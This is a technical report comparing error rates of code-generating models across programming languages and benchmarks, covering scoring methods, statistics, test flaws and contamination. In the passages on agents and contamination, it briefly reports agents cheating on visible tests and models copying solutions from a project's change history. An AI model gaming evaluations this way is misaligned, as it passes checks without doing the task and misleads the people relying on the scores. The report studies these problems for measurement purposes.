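# Error rates of code-generating models by programming language and library, and how practitioners perceive them

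## How errors in generated code are counted

Code-generating models are AI systems, nearly all of them large language models, that write computer programs from a description in ordinary language. Programmers use them to complete lines in an editor, to write whole functions and, with supporting software, to carry out multi-step work in existing projects. How often the resulting programs are wrong depends on the model, the difficulty of the task, the programming language and the libraries (collections of ready-made code) that the program uses. Researchers measure these differences by giving models large batches of tasks and running the code they write. Practitioners, the people who write or maintain software as part of their work, have their own views about where the tools are reliable. Comparing these measurements and views requires knowing what counts as an error.

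### One task in two languages

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, together with Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. One of the problems asks for a function that takes two lists of numbers and returns the numbers that appear in both, without repeats and in ascending order. When a model is asked to write this function once in Python and once in Rust, a harness (the software that passes the task to the model, runs its code and scores the result) tries to build each program, run it, and compare its output with the expected answer.

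Rust code must be compiled into machine instructions before it can run, while Python code has no separate build step. Suppose a program loops over the first list to collect the shared numbers and later uses that list again to get its length. In Rust, the simplest form of loop takes ownership of the list, so the original variable can no longer be used. The compiler stops with error E0382, which Rust's documentation defines as using a variable after its contents have been moved elsewhere. This is a compile error, and it leaves the test harness with no program to run. The same two steps cause no error in Python.

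Suppose the Python program sorts the shared numbers, starts its result with the first of them, and adds each later number that differs from the one before. This works until a test supplies an empty second list, as one of HumanEval's tests does. There is then no first number to take, and the program crashes while running with an IndexError. Course notes from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, illustrate this exception by requesting the fourth item of a three-item list. The equivalent Rust line also compiles and then halts at the same point. Programs that run too long are similar to crashes, since the harness has to kill them. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that sets the same tasks in twelve languages, allows six seconds per test.

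A program that omits a required sort still builds, runs and finishes, but it gives a wrong answer. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], for example, it returns [3, 2] when the test expects [2, 3].

There remains the program that passes and is wrong anyway:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The list is already correct after the middle line. The last line then converts it to a set, which has no fixed order, and back to a list. The result happens to stay sorted for the inputs in HumanEval's tests, but with [6, 8, 1] as both lists, the function returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8]. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found a ChatGPT program with this flaw that had passed HumanEval's tests.

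They then raised the average number of tests per problem from under ten to 764. The largest drop in scores ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts the score allowed, and some models changed places in the ranking. Harder benchmarks have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from real bug reports in open-source Python projects, and Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for about half of them. Of 11,041 code changes that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the new ones. In one task, the correct change converts a database password to text before passing it on. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 changes without the conversion passed.

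Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

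Such faults do not necessarily cancel out when the same tests are used for two languages. Rust's standard set type randomizes its order on each run, so a Rust version of the flawed function above would probably fail tests that the Python version passes. The language also affects which kind of failure is recorded. Adding the text "2" to the number 2 raises an error in Python only when that line runs, as an old Python tutorial shows, whereas the Rust compiler rejects it. The same mistake is therefore counted as a compile error in Rust but as a crash in Python, or not counted in Python if no test reaches the line. Totals of failed tasks are safer to compare across languages than counts of any one kind of failure.

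### Pass@1 and pass@k

The usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks for which the model's first program passes every test. A program that fails one test out of twenty therefore scores the same as one that does not build.

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a correct program on one occasion and a faulty one on the next. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k programs passes. One could estimate it by asking for k programs and looking, but the result jumps about from one trial to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n of programs for each task, count the c that are correct, and compute

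pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible draws of k programs that contain only failures. Subtracting it from one leaves the share with at least one success, which is also how *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the formula.

If a model writes ten programs for a task and four are correct, the formula gives a pass@1 of 1 − 6/10 = 0.40. For k = 3, there are C(6, 3) = 20 ways to draw three failures and C(10, 3) = 120 ways to draw any three programs, so pass@3 is 1 − 20/120, or about 0.83. The simpler estimate 1 − 0.6³ gives 0.78, but it assumes that programs are drawn with replacement, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. The benchmark's pass@k score is the average over all tasks.

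The score depends heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval tasks when it generated one program per task and 70.2% when it generated a hundred. But the higher figure is relevant only if someone can tell which of the hundred programs is right, and a programmer who sees a single suggestion in an editor has no others to choose from. Ivanova and colleagues use pass@1 as their main score.

### Sampling error

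If a model solves 70 of 100 Python tasks, another 100 tasks of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For pass-or-fail scores, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1−p)/n), which here is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 61% to 79%.

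Let the same model score 62% in Rust. Whether the gap of eight points means anything depends on how the tasks were chosen. With a separate hundred tasks for each language, the two errors combine (as the square root of the sum of their squares) to 6.7 points, and the interval for the gap takes in zero comfortably. With the same hundred tasks in both languages, one can work from the difference on each task, and a hard task then drags down both scores together instead of only one. The gain depends on how far the two languages agree about which tasks are hard. These are invented results, all with 70% in Python and 62% in Rust:

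| Design | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks in each language | 6.7 points | −5 to 21 |
| Same tasks; 19 pass only in Python, 11 only in Rust | 5.4 points | −3 to 19 |
| Same tasks; 10 pass only in Python, 2 only in Rust | 3.4 points | 1 to 15 |

Only the last design gives good reason to think the gap is real. Measured gaps between languages are sometimes smaller and sometimes much larger than eight points, so this arithmetic matters when interpreting them.

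Running the model several times on each task also helps, up to a point. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise from variation in a model's answers to the same question and noise from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the first kind. For two typical models scoring near 50% on HumanEval, Wang puts the smallest detectable gap at 11 points when comparing overall scores, and at 2 to 4 points when comparing task by task and averaging repeated answers.

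Ten answers to each of 100 tasks are not 1,000 independent results, and counting them that way would wrongly shrink the standard error in the example from 4.6 points to 1.4. Miller makes the same point about a question translated into many languages. It also applies to a benchmark like Multi-LCB, where 100 tasks in twelve programming languages are still 100 tasks. According to *evalci* (2026), a software package for such comparisons, even a two-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise.

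### Languages, libraries, frameworks and versions

A language, such as Python or Rust, is a set of rules for writing programs together with the tools that run them. A library is code that other people have written for use in that language. NumPy, for example, does fast arithmetic on tables of numbers. Programs use a library by calling its functions, and those functions and the parameters they accept make up its API. A framework, such as Django for Python websites, is a larger library that supplies the basic structure of an application and calls the programmer's code at set points.

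Languages and libraries change between versions, so the harness has to fix a version of each, and a careless choice can create errors that look like the model's. For example, code that uses the `edit_only` parameter, introduced in Django 4.1, fails on Django 4.0 even if its logic is correct. Ivanova and colleagues list version 21 of the Java tools in their description of the set-up but version 8 in their appendix. A program that uses records, a Java feature that became standard in version 16, would compile under version 21 but count as a compile error under version 8.

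Scores by language and scores by library measure different things. HumanEval problems and contest problems require little beyond the language itself. Ivanova and colleagues note that their own benchmark does not test the use of third-party APIs either.

### Single attempts and coding agents

In the single-attempt setting described so far, the model writes one program and cannot run or correct it. A missing import therefore makes the attempt fail, just as a misunderstood problem does. A coding agent is a model that can edit files, run commands and tests, and revise its work over many steps.

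The same task can be used to test a single attempt or an agent working over many turns. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, took 100 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that researchers normally use for single attempts, and put each in a small project folder with all its tests and a script to run them. Their agents had up to 40 turns and ten minutes per problem, and the prompt said that only these tests mattered.

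A compile error that an agent repairs two steps later doesn't affect the final score, but it does add to the bill. Every repair uses output tokens, the word pieces that a model generates and providers charge for. Wu and colleagues therefore recorded tokens as well as successes, and later tested every intermediate program the agents had saved.

Pass@k does not capture how agents revise their code. Chen and colleagues presented it as an approximation of how programmers work by trial and error, but its k programs are generated independently, whereas an agent reads the error message before writing the next version. Agent benchmarks also differ in whether agents can see the tests. Wu and colleagues showed agents all the tests, reasoning that programmers do not hide theirs, and found cheating in only two runs. SWE-bench Verified hides its tests, so an agent has to judge when the work is done.

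### Contamination

A model's score means little if the answers were in its training data. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of GitHub, where more than ten projects contained solutions to problems from one contest website. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so the training data of any later model may include it.

OpenAI likens contamination to giving students the exam questions and answers beforehand. It found that its GPT-5.2, given a short fragment of one SWE-bench Verified task, named the right file and function and produced the right fix. Models from Anthropic and Google reproduced similar details of other tasks. Agents can also get the answer without having seen it in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models solved SWE-Bench Pro tasks by copying the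 solution from the project's change history.

The common defence against contamination is to use only tasks published after a model's training data ends. Ivanova and colleagues plotted scores by the month in which each task appeared and found higher scores on older tasks, with step-like drops around the models' cut-off dates. They allow that newer contest problems may also be harder. That could explain a slow decline, but probably not sudden drops that coincide with the cut-offs. Contamination is a bigger concern when comparing languages than when comparing models, because published solutions to a problem may be plentiful in one language and absent in another, which would raise the score only in the first language.

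Ivanova and colleagues restrict their main results to tasks from February to May 2025. Those tasks were not in the training data of the models they tested, but they may well be in the training data of a model released in late 2026.

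## Error rates by language when the model gets one attempt

A fair comparison between languages requires the same problems and equally strict tests in each. This is difficult because a test is usually code written in a particular language.

### Putting one task to a model in many languages

Early multilingual benchmarks translated both the problems and their tests. MultiPL-E (Cassano et al., 2023) converted the Python problems and tests of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short exercises, into 19 languages. For example, one HumanEval problem requires a function that returns the numbers two lists share. In Python, a test could read `assert common([5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2]) == [2, 3]`. A Java version has to build three list objects and compare two of them with a method call, because `==` in Java checks whether two variables point to the same object, which is false for separate lists that hold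 the same numbers. If the translator gets this wrong, correct Java programs fail. Somebody has to write such conversion rules for every language, which is the main reason Ivanova and colleagues give for avoiding translation.

Their benchmark, Multi-LCB, keeps the problem text and checks only what a program reads and prints, so the harness can test programs in any language the same way. In this format the example becomes two lines of input, `5 3 2 8` and `3 2`, and one expected line of output, `2 3`. Problems from the contest sites AtCoder and Codeforces already use this format. Problems from LeetCode, a site for practising interview questions, ask for a function instead, so Ivanova and colleagues wrote a converter that turns lists into lines of text. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert programmer in the target language and labels the answer space with that language's name, but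 is otherwise the same for every language. The researchers also read about 500 tasks by hand and found no inconsistencies caused by language-dependent features.

The drawback is that every program must now parse text, which takes one short line in Python and more in Java or Go. Ivanova and colleagues found that crashes were far more common in Java, C# and Go than in Python, which they attribute to input handling. A Multi-LCB score therefore reflects both how well a model solves the problem and how well it reads the input, and the balance between the two varies by language.

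The only outside check on the set-up covers Python. Ivanova and colleagues compared 17 published Python scores from LiveCodeBench, the benchmark that Multi-LCB extends, with their own. The average difference was about three points, which they attribute to natural variation. But Multi-LCB gave the lower score in 16 of the 17 comparisons. Chance would raise scores about as often as it lowered them, so something in the set-up probably lowers scores by a few points even in Python. Its effect in the other eleven languages is unknown.

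### Twenty-four models on identical tasks

Ivanova and colleagues tested 24 publicly available models, counting two of them twice because they ran at two levels of reasoning effort. For the tasks from February to May 2025, each model wrote ten programs per task in each language. These are the average pass@1 scores, in percent, for six of the models and eight of the languages:

| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Go | Ruby | C# | Rust | Scala | Mean of all 12 |
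|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium effort) | 71.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 70.2 | 57.3 | 70.5 | 54.1 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0 | 75.8 | 73.9 | 56.7 | 49.4 | 66.5 | 47.7 | 57.6 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 55.0 | 62.4 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 32.4 | 45.3 | 43.3 | 31.5 | 32.4 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 27.5 | 26.9 | 30.5 | 23.9 | 24.6 | 28.5 | 24.7 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
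| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 11.5 | 18.3 | 29.9 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 22.7 |

The gap between Rust and Python error rates varies widely by model. Rust is worse by a negligible 0.6 points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by 26 points for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, and by 62 points for Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B. Someone choosing between the top two models by Python score would pick the Qwen model, which is much weaker than GPT-OSS-120B in Rust, Ruby and Go.

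These gaps are too large to be sampling error. The pass@10 scores are all multiples of 1/131, so the February to May window must hold 131 tasks. Even when calculated as if the two languages had separate tasks, which overstates the error, the standard error of Qwen's Python–Rust gap is under six points. Differences of two or three points, however, could be sampling error. In each of the six entries with the highest averages, C++ or Java leads Python by at most 2.1 points, which is best read as a tie. Ivanova and colleagues' statement that Python consistently outperforms the other languages is true of the averages over all models (48% for Python, about 44% for Java and C++, under 29% for Scala), but weaker models and Python specialists produce most of that lead.

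With ten attempts per problem (pass@10), Qwen3-235B-Thinking reaches 87.0% in Python and 82.4% in Rust, so the 26-point gap at one attempt shrinks to less than five. The model can solve nearly as many of these problems in Rust as in Python, but any single attempt in Rust is much less likely to work. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B rises from 64.4% to 84.0% in Python but only from 2.8% to 18.3% in Rust, so it still fails most of the Rust problems. A programmer who sees a single suggestion would find both models bad at Rust, though it would be worth asking the Qwen model again.

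Some of the gaps may be due more to the test harness than to the models. GPT-OSS-120B scores almost the same in ten languages but 13 to 17 points lower in C# and Scala. As with Java, the appendix lists old tools for both. It gives Scala 2.11.8, released in 2016, and Mono for C#, although the main text names .NET 8. But the old Scala compiler can't lower every model's score by the same amount, since DeepSeek-R1 scores only four points lower in Scala than in Python.

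Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scores 28.8% in TypeScript but 6.3% in JavaScript. TypeScript is JavaScript with type annotations, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap. Multi-LCB runs TypeScript in Deno and JavaScript in Node.js. The likeliest explanation is that the model's usual way of reading input fails in one of the two, though this is a guess.

Wrong answers are the largest group of failures in nearly every language and for nearly every model. C++, Java, Rust and Go also have compile errors. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the gaps between languages to these additional errors, citing C++ and Rust as examples. However, the strongest models perform no worse in C++, which contradicts this explanation for that language.

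### Overfitting to Python, and contamination

A model overfits when it learns patterns that hold only for its training data. Ivanova and colleagues plot each model's Python score against its average across the languages and find that nearly every model does better in Python, which they present as evidence of overfitting to Python. The gap is small for the largest reasoning models and very large for the two Nemotron models, which score 64.4% and 56.0% in Python but average 22.7% and 19.8% across the languages.

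Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has no reasoning mode, scores only 27.5% in Python but 24.7% in Rust. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B scores more than twice as high in Python but solves almost no Rust tasks. In this case, skill at contest problems mostly did not carry over between languages. Ivanova and colleagues suspect that reasoning training relied too heavily on Python. Pass@1 does not distinguish a model that writes bad Rust from one that answers in Python whatever the prompt asks for, and the two problems might need different remedies. "Overfitting" is a loose word for this, because the Python scores come from recent tasks and reflect real ability, though that ability does not extend across languages.

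The evidence that contamination differs by language is much weaker. The paper's abstract presents this as a finding, but its appendix shows the same decline in monthly scores for every language (from about 80% to 60% among the top models) and describes the causes as systematic "rather than language-specific".

The published scores allow a rough test of whether solutions to old problems leaked mainly in Python. If they did, Python scores should fall the most between the full set of 1,055 tasks, most of them older, and the 131 recent ones. For Qwen3-235B-Thinking, Python falls by 11.6 points, C++ by 10.8, Rust by 11.1 and Ruby by 15.6, so Python does not stand out. For Qwen3-32B, Python falls by 19.9 points and Rust by 11.3, but Rust started much lower, and the proportional losses are closer, at 26% and 22%. Language-specific contamination may well exist, but these scores don't establish it.

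The recent tasks may also have leaked into the training data of the GPT-OSS models. Ivanova and colleagues give the models' approximate training cut-off as August 5, 2025, which is after the last task. OpenAI released the models that day, so the real cut-off must be earlier, but their table does not establish that it was before February. A leak would inflate GPT-OSS-120B's overall performance, but it would not easily explain why the model does equally well in Rust, Ruby and Python.

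### Nine languages on LeetCode

Multi-LCB covers only widely used languages. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, also tested less popular ones, including Erlang (46th on the TIOBE popularity index) and Racket (unranked). They had five models write one program for each of 3,011 free LeetCode problems in each of nine languages, and LeetCode's own judging system ran the resulting 135,495 programs. Gu and colleagues think that AI tools favour languages that are already popular, and the title refers to the saying that the rich get richer. They argue the same from a companion experiment on web frameworks.

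The table below gives their pass@1 scores in percent. The last two rows are about the gap between the languages they call popular (Python, C++, C, Java and JavaScript) and those they call less popular (Go, Rust, Erlang and Racket).

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.8 | 67.9 | 62.9 | 42.0 | 37.0 |
| Java | 79.4 | 68.6 | 65.9 | 45.5 | 32.5 |
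| C++ | 78.8 | 68.6 | 64.3 | 41.7 | 30.2 |
| Go | 76.8 | 50.2 | 55.9 | 39.2 | 33.1 |
| JavaScript | 75.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 | 45.6 | 38.6 |
| Rust | 71.2 | 51.8 | 50.4 | 24.0 | 2.2 |
| C | 67.8 | 58.6 | 47.1 | 38.4 | 21.7 |
| Erlang | 24.3 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Racket | 20.8 | 17.1 | 11.1 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Gap as published | 44.8 | 42.3 | 40.5 | 33.1 | 28.9 |
| Gap recomputed from the scores | 28.0 | 35.6 | 31.6 | 26.0 | 22.4 |

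The published gaps between popular and less popular languages do not follow from the scores. For DeepSeek-V3, the published gap is 44.8 points, but the popular languages average 76.3% and the others 48.3%, a difference of 28.0. Moving Go, which arguably does not belong in the less popular group, out of that group raises the difference only to 37.5. The published gap is too high for all five models. Gu and colleagues also write that the gap on hard problems runs from 58 to 95 points, but it cannot exceed 63 because no model solves more than 63% of the hard problems in any language. Their counts support a milder version of the claim, since DeepSeek-V3 scores 40 points higher in Python than in Erlang on easy problems and 55 points higher on hard ones.

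The grouping also hides differences between individual languages. DeepSeek-V3 does about as well in Go as in the popular languages on average, and better than in C, while its Rust score is five points below that average. Nearly all of the gap between the groups comes from Erlang and Racket. The types of error should help explain why the model does so badly in those two.

Gu and colleagues observe that failures in Erlang and Racket are mostly compile errors, while failures in popular languages are mostly wrong answers or runtime errors. They infer that the models cannot write even valid syntax in the less popular languages. But LeetCode records a Python or JavaScript program that cannot start as a runtime error, so four of the five models show no compile errors in those two languages. The exception, DeepSeek-V3, shows some compile errors and no wrong answers in either language, probably because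 the compile-error and wrong-answer columns are swapped. Languages can therefore be compared only on compile and runtime errors combined.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 726 programs in Python that did not run to the end, 757 in C++, 778 in Java and 781 in JavaScript, or about a quarter of its programs in each language. These counts would probably differ more across such different languages if hard problems or difficult syntax were the cause.

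A cause that does not depend on the language would fit better, and missing starter code could be one. LeetCode fixes the name and parameters of the function it will call and shows them to human users as starter code. The prompt template that Gu and colleagues print contains no starter code, so the model would have had to remember or guess them. A wrong name crashes a Python program and stops a Java program from compiling. Published LeetCode solutions in Erlang are rare, so a model would have little to remember. This would also account for Gemini 2.0 Flash failing all 3,011 problems in Erlang, 765 of them easy, which looks more like one repeated mistake than thousands of separate ones. Running the experiment again with the starter code included would test this explanation.

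The cleaning step may also have caused errors. Before submission, a script extracted the code from each response and deleted comments and debugging statements, although Gu and colleagues also say that they submitted solutions without modification. One rule deletes `console.log(...)`, the JavaScript command for printing a message, up to the first closing bracket. This turns `console.log(sum(1, 2));` into `);`, and the program no longer parses, so the script could add errors in JavaScript. The rules for Erlang and Racket only remove lines that start with a comment sign, which should be harmless, so cleaning is unlikely to explain the lowest scores. Gu and colleagues did not submit any uncleaned programs for comparison.

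Contamination probably also widens the gap. Gu and colleagues write that they selected newly released problems from 2025, but LeetCode adds only a few hundred problems a year, so most of the 3,011 must be older. Solutions to those older problems in Python, Java and C++ are plentiful online.

### Why Elixir came first in AutoCodeBench

*AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an opposite result. It tested more than 30 models on 3,920 problems in 20 languages, and the best model overall, Claude Opus 4, scored highest in Elixir, a small language related to Erlang. Claude Opus 4 solved 80.3% of the Elixir problems, 68.9% of the Racket problems and 40.3% of the Python problems, which made Racket its fourth-best language and Python its sixteenth.

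Both experiments tested the same version of DeepSeek-V3. In the LeetCode experiment it scored 79.8% in Python and 20.8% in Racket, but in AutoCodeBench it scored 36.7% in Python and 59.2% in Racket. The same model cannot be both better and worse at Racket than at Python, so at least one of the language rankings, and possibly both, depends on something besides ability.

AutoCodeBench has a different set of 184 to 200 problems for each language. Chou and colleagues at Tencent produced them almost entirely by machine. For Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Shell, a model rewrote a piece of real code as a self-contained solution and wrote inputs to test it. The expected outputs came from running the solution, and the model then wrote a problem description to match. The problems for the other 14 languages, for which Chou and colleagues had less material, are translations of problems left over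 from the first six, with Elixir's translated from Python.

A filter then removed the easy problems, which were those that a mid-sized model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, solved in all ten attempts. This removed about a quarter of the Python problems. But a model that writes poor Elixir will fail easy Elixir problems, so these stay in the benchmark. Chou and colleagues think this is the likely reason top models do better in the small languages.

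Two more of their results also suggest that the Elixir problems are easier than the Python ones. First, 97.5% of the Elixir problems were solved by at least one model, compared with 63.3% of the Python problems and 52.8% of the PHP problems. Some of the unsolved problems may have faulty tests, but either way the Python set is far less solvable. Second, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a tiny model, scores 35.4% in Elixir and 12.2% in Python, and it is unlikely that a model of that size is three times as good at Elixir as at Python.

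AutoCodeBench-Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, keeps only problems that models solved at least twice, favouring those that few models solved. Elixir keeps 61 of its 198 problems, and Claude Opus 4's score on it falls to 65.6%, ninth of the twenty languages. Elixir's lead over Python shrinks from 40 points to 8.7, about one standard error with so few problems. Some of this narrowing is automatic, because selecting problems by how many models solved them evens out scores across languages, whatever caused the differences. The Lite ranking therefore doesn't show that Elixir is really ninth. Together with the other evidence, though, it shows that Elixir's 80.3% is no evidence that models write Elixir better than Python.

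The Racket result is still somewhat useful because AutoCodeBench gives the name of every function that the tests call, along with example calls. With this information, DeepSeek-V3 wrote working code for well over half of the benchmark's Racket problems. Even if those problems were easy, this is evidence against the idea that the model cannot produce valid Racket, and it makes the suspicion about missing starter code more plausible.

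Models can also be compared fairly within one language, since they all faced the same problems there. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 40.3%, 42.3% and 40.3% in Python, but 68.9%, 45.4% and 52.6% in Racket. Chou and colleagues found the same pattern across groups of languages, with models differing little in the popular ones and widely in the small ones. In Multi-LCB, too, how two models compare in Python does little to predict how they compare in other languages.

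### Rust and the strength of the model

*PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) tested six models on the same 1,651 problems from two Japanese contest sites in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. It set a separate time limit for each language, at three times what the slowest reference solution needed. Slow languages like Python are therefore at less of a disadvantage than in Multi-LCB, which has one limit for all languages. *PROBE*'s figures are shares of individual tests passed, so they are higher than pass@1 would be.

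| Model | Python tests passed | Rust tests passed | Rust programs that did not compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 67% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57% | 55% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44% | 34% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 41% | 31% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38% | 24% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 36% | 25% | 31% |

The two commercial models lose two or three points in Rust, and the four small open ones lose between ten and fourteen. Compile errors account for most of the loss. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that larger models handle Rust's strict rules better even though their training data contains comparatively little Rust. The tasks come from a dataset published in 2021 together with millions of solutions, so any of the models may have been trained on them. If anything, that should have improved results in Python more than in Rust, and the gap for GPT-4.1 mini is still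 small.

Among small models, the best one depends on the language. Arefin (2026), in *Beyond Pass Rate*, ran nine open models on 2,707 LeetCode problems in 12 languages. Yi-Coder-9B had the best average, 23.6%, and led in several of the conventional languages. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B was especially competitive in C#, JavaScript, Ruby, Swift and TypeScript, while Gemma 2 27B was the strongest in Go and Scala. The results cover only 1,728 problems in Python but about 2,600 in every other language, so the Python scores are not strictly comparable with the rest.

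Compile errors make up 63% of the failures in Arefin's data, while wrong answers are the most common failure in Multi-LCB. Weaker models explain part of the difference. The format may explain some of the rest, because LeetCode rejects programs whose function lacks the expected form, while Multi-LCB accepts any complete program that reads and prints text.

All five experiments, including PROBE, which appeared in July 2026, tested only models from 2025 or earlier. PROBE's pattern is not enough to conclude that the much stronger models of late 2026 have no gap in Rust. GPT-OSS-120B fits that conclusion, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking has the highest Python score in Multi-LCB and scores 26 points lower in Rust. A newer model's Python score is therefore a poor guide to its Rust score, and the gap has to be measured for each model separately.

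## Error rates by language when the model can run and fix its code

The scores so far are for single attempts. A compiler or a test reports many of the errors that make these scores differ between languages, and a coding agent can often repair them.

### The agent loop

An agent writes a program to a file, runs commands to build and test it, reads their output, and writes a new version. Each round is one turn. The loop ends when the agent submits its program or reaches a limit on turns, time or money.

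A Rust program that loops over a list by value and then uses the list again fails to compile, with error E0382, and a model with only one attempt can't fix it. An agent can read the compiler's message, which names the variable, points to the loop that took ownership of the list, and suggests looping over a reference instead. Adding a single `&` fixes the error, so the program builds, the tests run, and the task can count as solved.

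Repairing compile errors can close much of the gap between languages, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 tasks in Python at the first attempt and 50 in Rust, where 25 programs do not compile and 25 give wrong answers. If an agent repairs every compile error, and the repaired programs are right as often as those that compiled the first time (50 out of 75), Rust gains about 17 tasks and the gap falls from 20 points to about 3. This takes at least 25 extra turns. An agent that can see the tests will also repair some wrong answers in both languages.

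The loop cannot correct errors that no tool reports. The Python function that returned its numbers out of order for some inputs passed all of HumanEval's tests, so an agent working with those tests would have submitted it. The loop also fails when the agent cannot fix an error even after reading the message, which is more likely in a language that the model knows poorly.

### Success and cost in four languages

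Wu and colleagues tested five models on their 100 contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, a small functional language with a strict type checker, for a total of 2,000 runs. Google's Gemma 4 (26B) and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 (35B) are small open models that the researchers ran on their own server. GLM-5.2 is a stronger open model, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All five used the same agent program, mini-swe-agent, and the problems had a median of 22 visible tests each.

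In the table, "solved" is the share of runs in which at least one version of the program passed every test, even if the agent didn't submit it. The last three columns compare each language's output tokens with Python's on the same problem.

| Model | Solved: Python | Java | Rust | OCaml | Tokens: Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 84% | 82% | 86% | 62% | 0.85× | 1.07× | 1.44× |
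| Qwen3.6 | 84% | 79% | 84% | 77% | 1.21× | 1.20× | 1.69× |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 97% | 99% | 1.34× | 1.57× | 1.54× |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 1.30× | 1.36× | 1.30× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 96% | 96% | 95% | 1.18× | 1.16× | 1.28× |

Gemma loses 22 points in OCaml. Every other difference between languages for the same model is seven points or less, and Sonnet's lowest score is in Python. Differences of that size on 100 problems are hard to tell from noise.

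GLM-5.2's rates exclude about a quarter of its runs. In Python, 75 of its runs solved the problem and 26 hit the ten-minute limit, so its 100% success rate must count only runs that produced some output. Timeouts were about as common in the other three languages, so the comparison between languages should still hold.

Small open models lost ten points or more in Rust when they had a single attempt. Gemma and Qwen lose nothing when they can run and fix their code. Both are newer than the models in the single-attempt experiments and may simply be better at Rust, but the loop clearly helped Qwen. Its median run took one turn to reach a correct program in Python, three in Rust and six in OCaml.

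### How the token ratios are calculated

Models use far more tokens on hard problems than on easy ones in any language, and a few very hard problems can dominate an average. Wu and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects model, a statistical method for data in which the same items recur under different conditions. It gives each problem its own baseline token use and estimates how much each language raises or lowers it.

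The calculation uses the logarithm of the token count because a harder language tends to multiply the number of tokens a problem takes. Suppose one problem takes 600 tokens in Python and 900 in OCaml, and another takes 20,000 and 30,000. The differences are 300 and 10,000 tokens, but the ratio is 1.5 in both cases, and equal ratios become equal distances on a logarithmic scale. In the fitted models, the choice of problem accounted for between 73% and 97% of the variation in token use, which would have hidden the effect of language without a separate baseline for each problem.

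The five models used 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python, and all five 95% intervals lie entirely above 1. Every model except Gemma also used more tokens in Java and Rust than in Python, while Gemma showed no reliable difference for either language. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 used slightly more tokens in Rust than in OCaml, though the intervals overlap almost completely.

These ratios describe a typical problem, and the overall averages can look quite different. Dividing all the tokens that Sonnet used, including those in failed runs, by the number of problems it solved gives 6,099 tokens per success in Python, 5,648 in OCaml and 4,534 in Rust. Of the four languages, Python takes Sonnet the fewest tokens on a typical problem but the most per success, because a few hard problems happened to take very long in Python. For Gemma, tokens per success are consistent with the ratio,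 at 45,390 in OCaml and 31,768 in Python.

OCaml runs use more tokens than Python runs, and longer programs explain very little of the difference. Across the three open models, the median finished program was 190 tokens long in Python and 272 in OCaml, while the median run used 2,548 tokens in Python and 6,706 in OCaml.

### Where the extra tokens go

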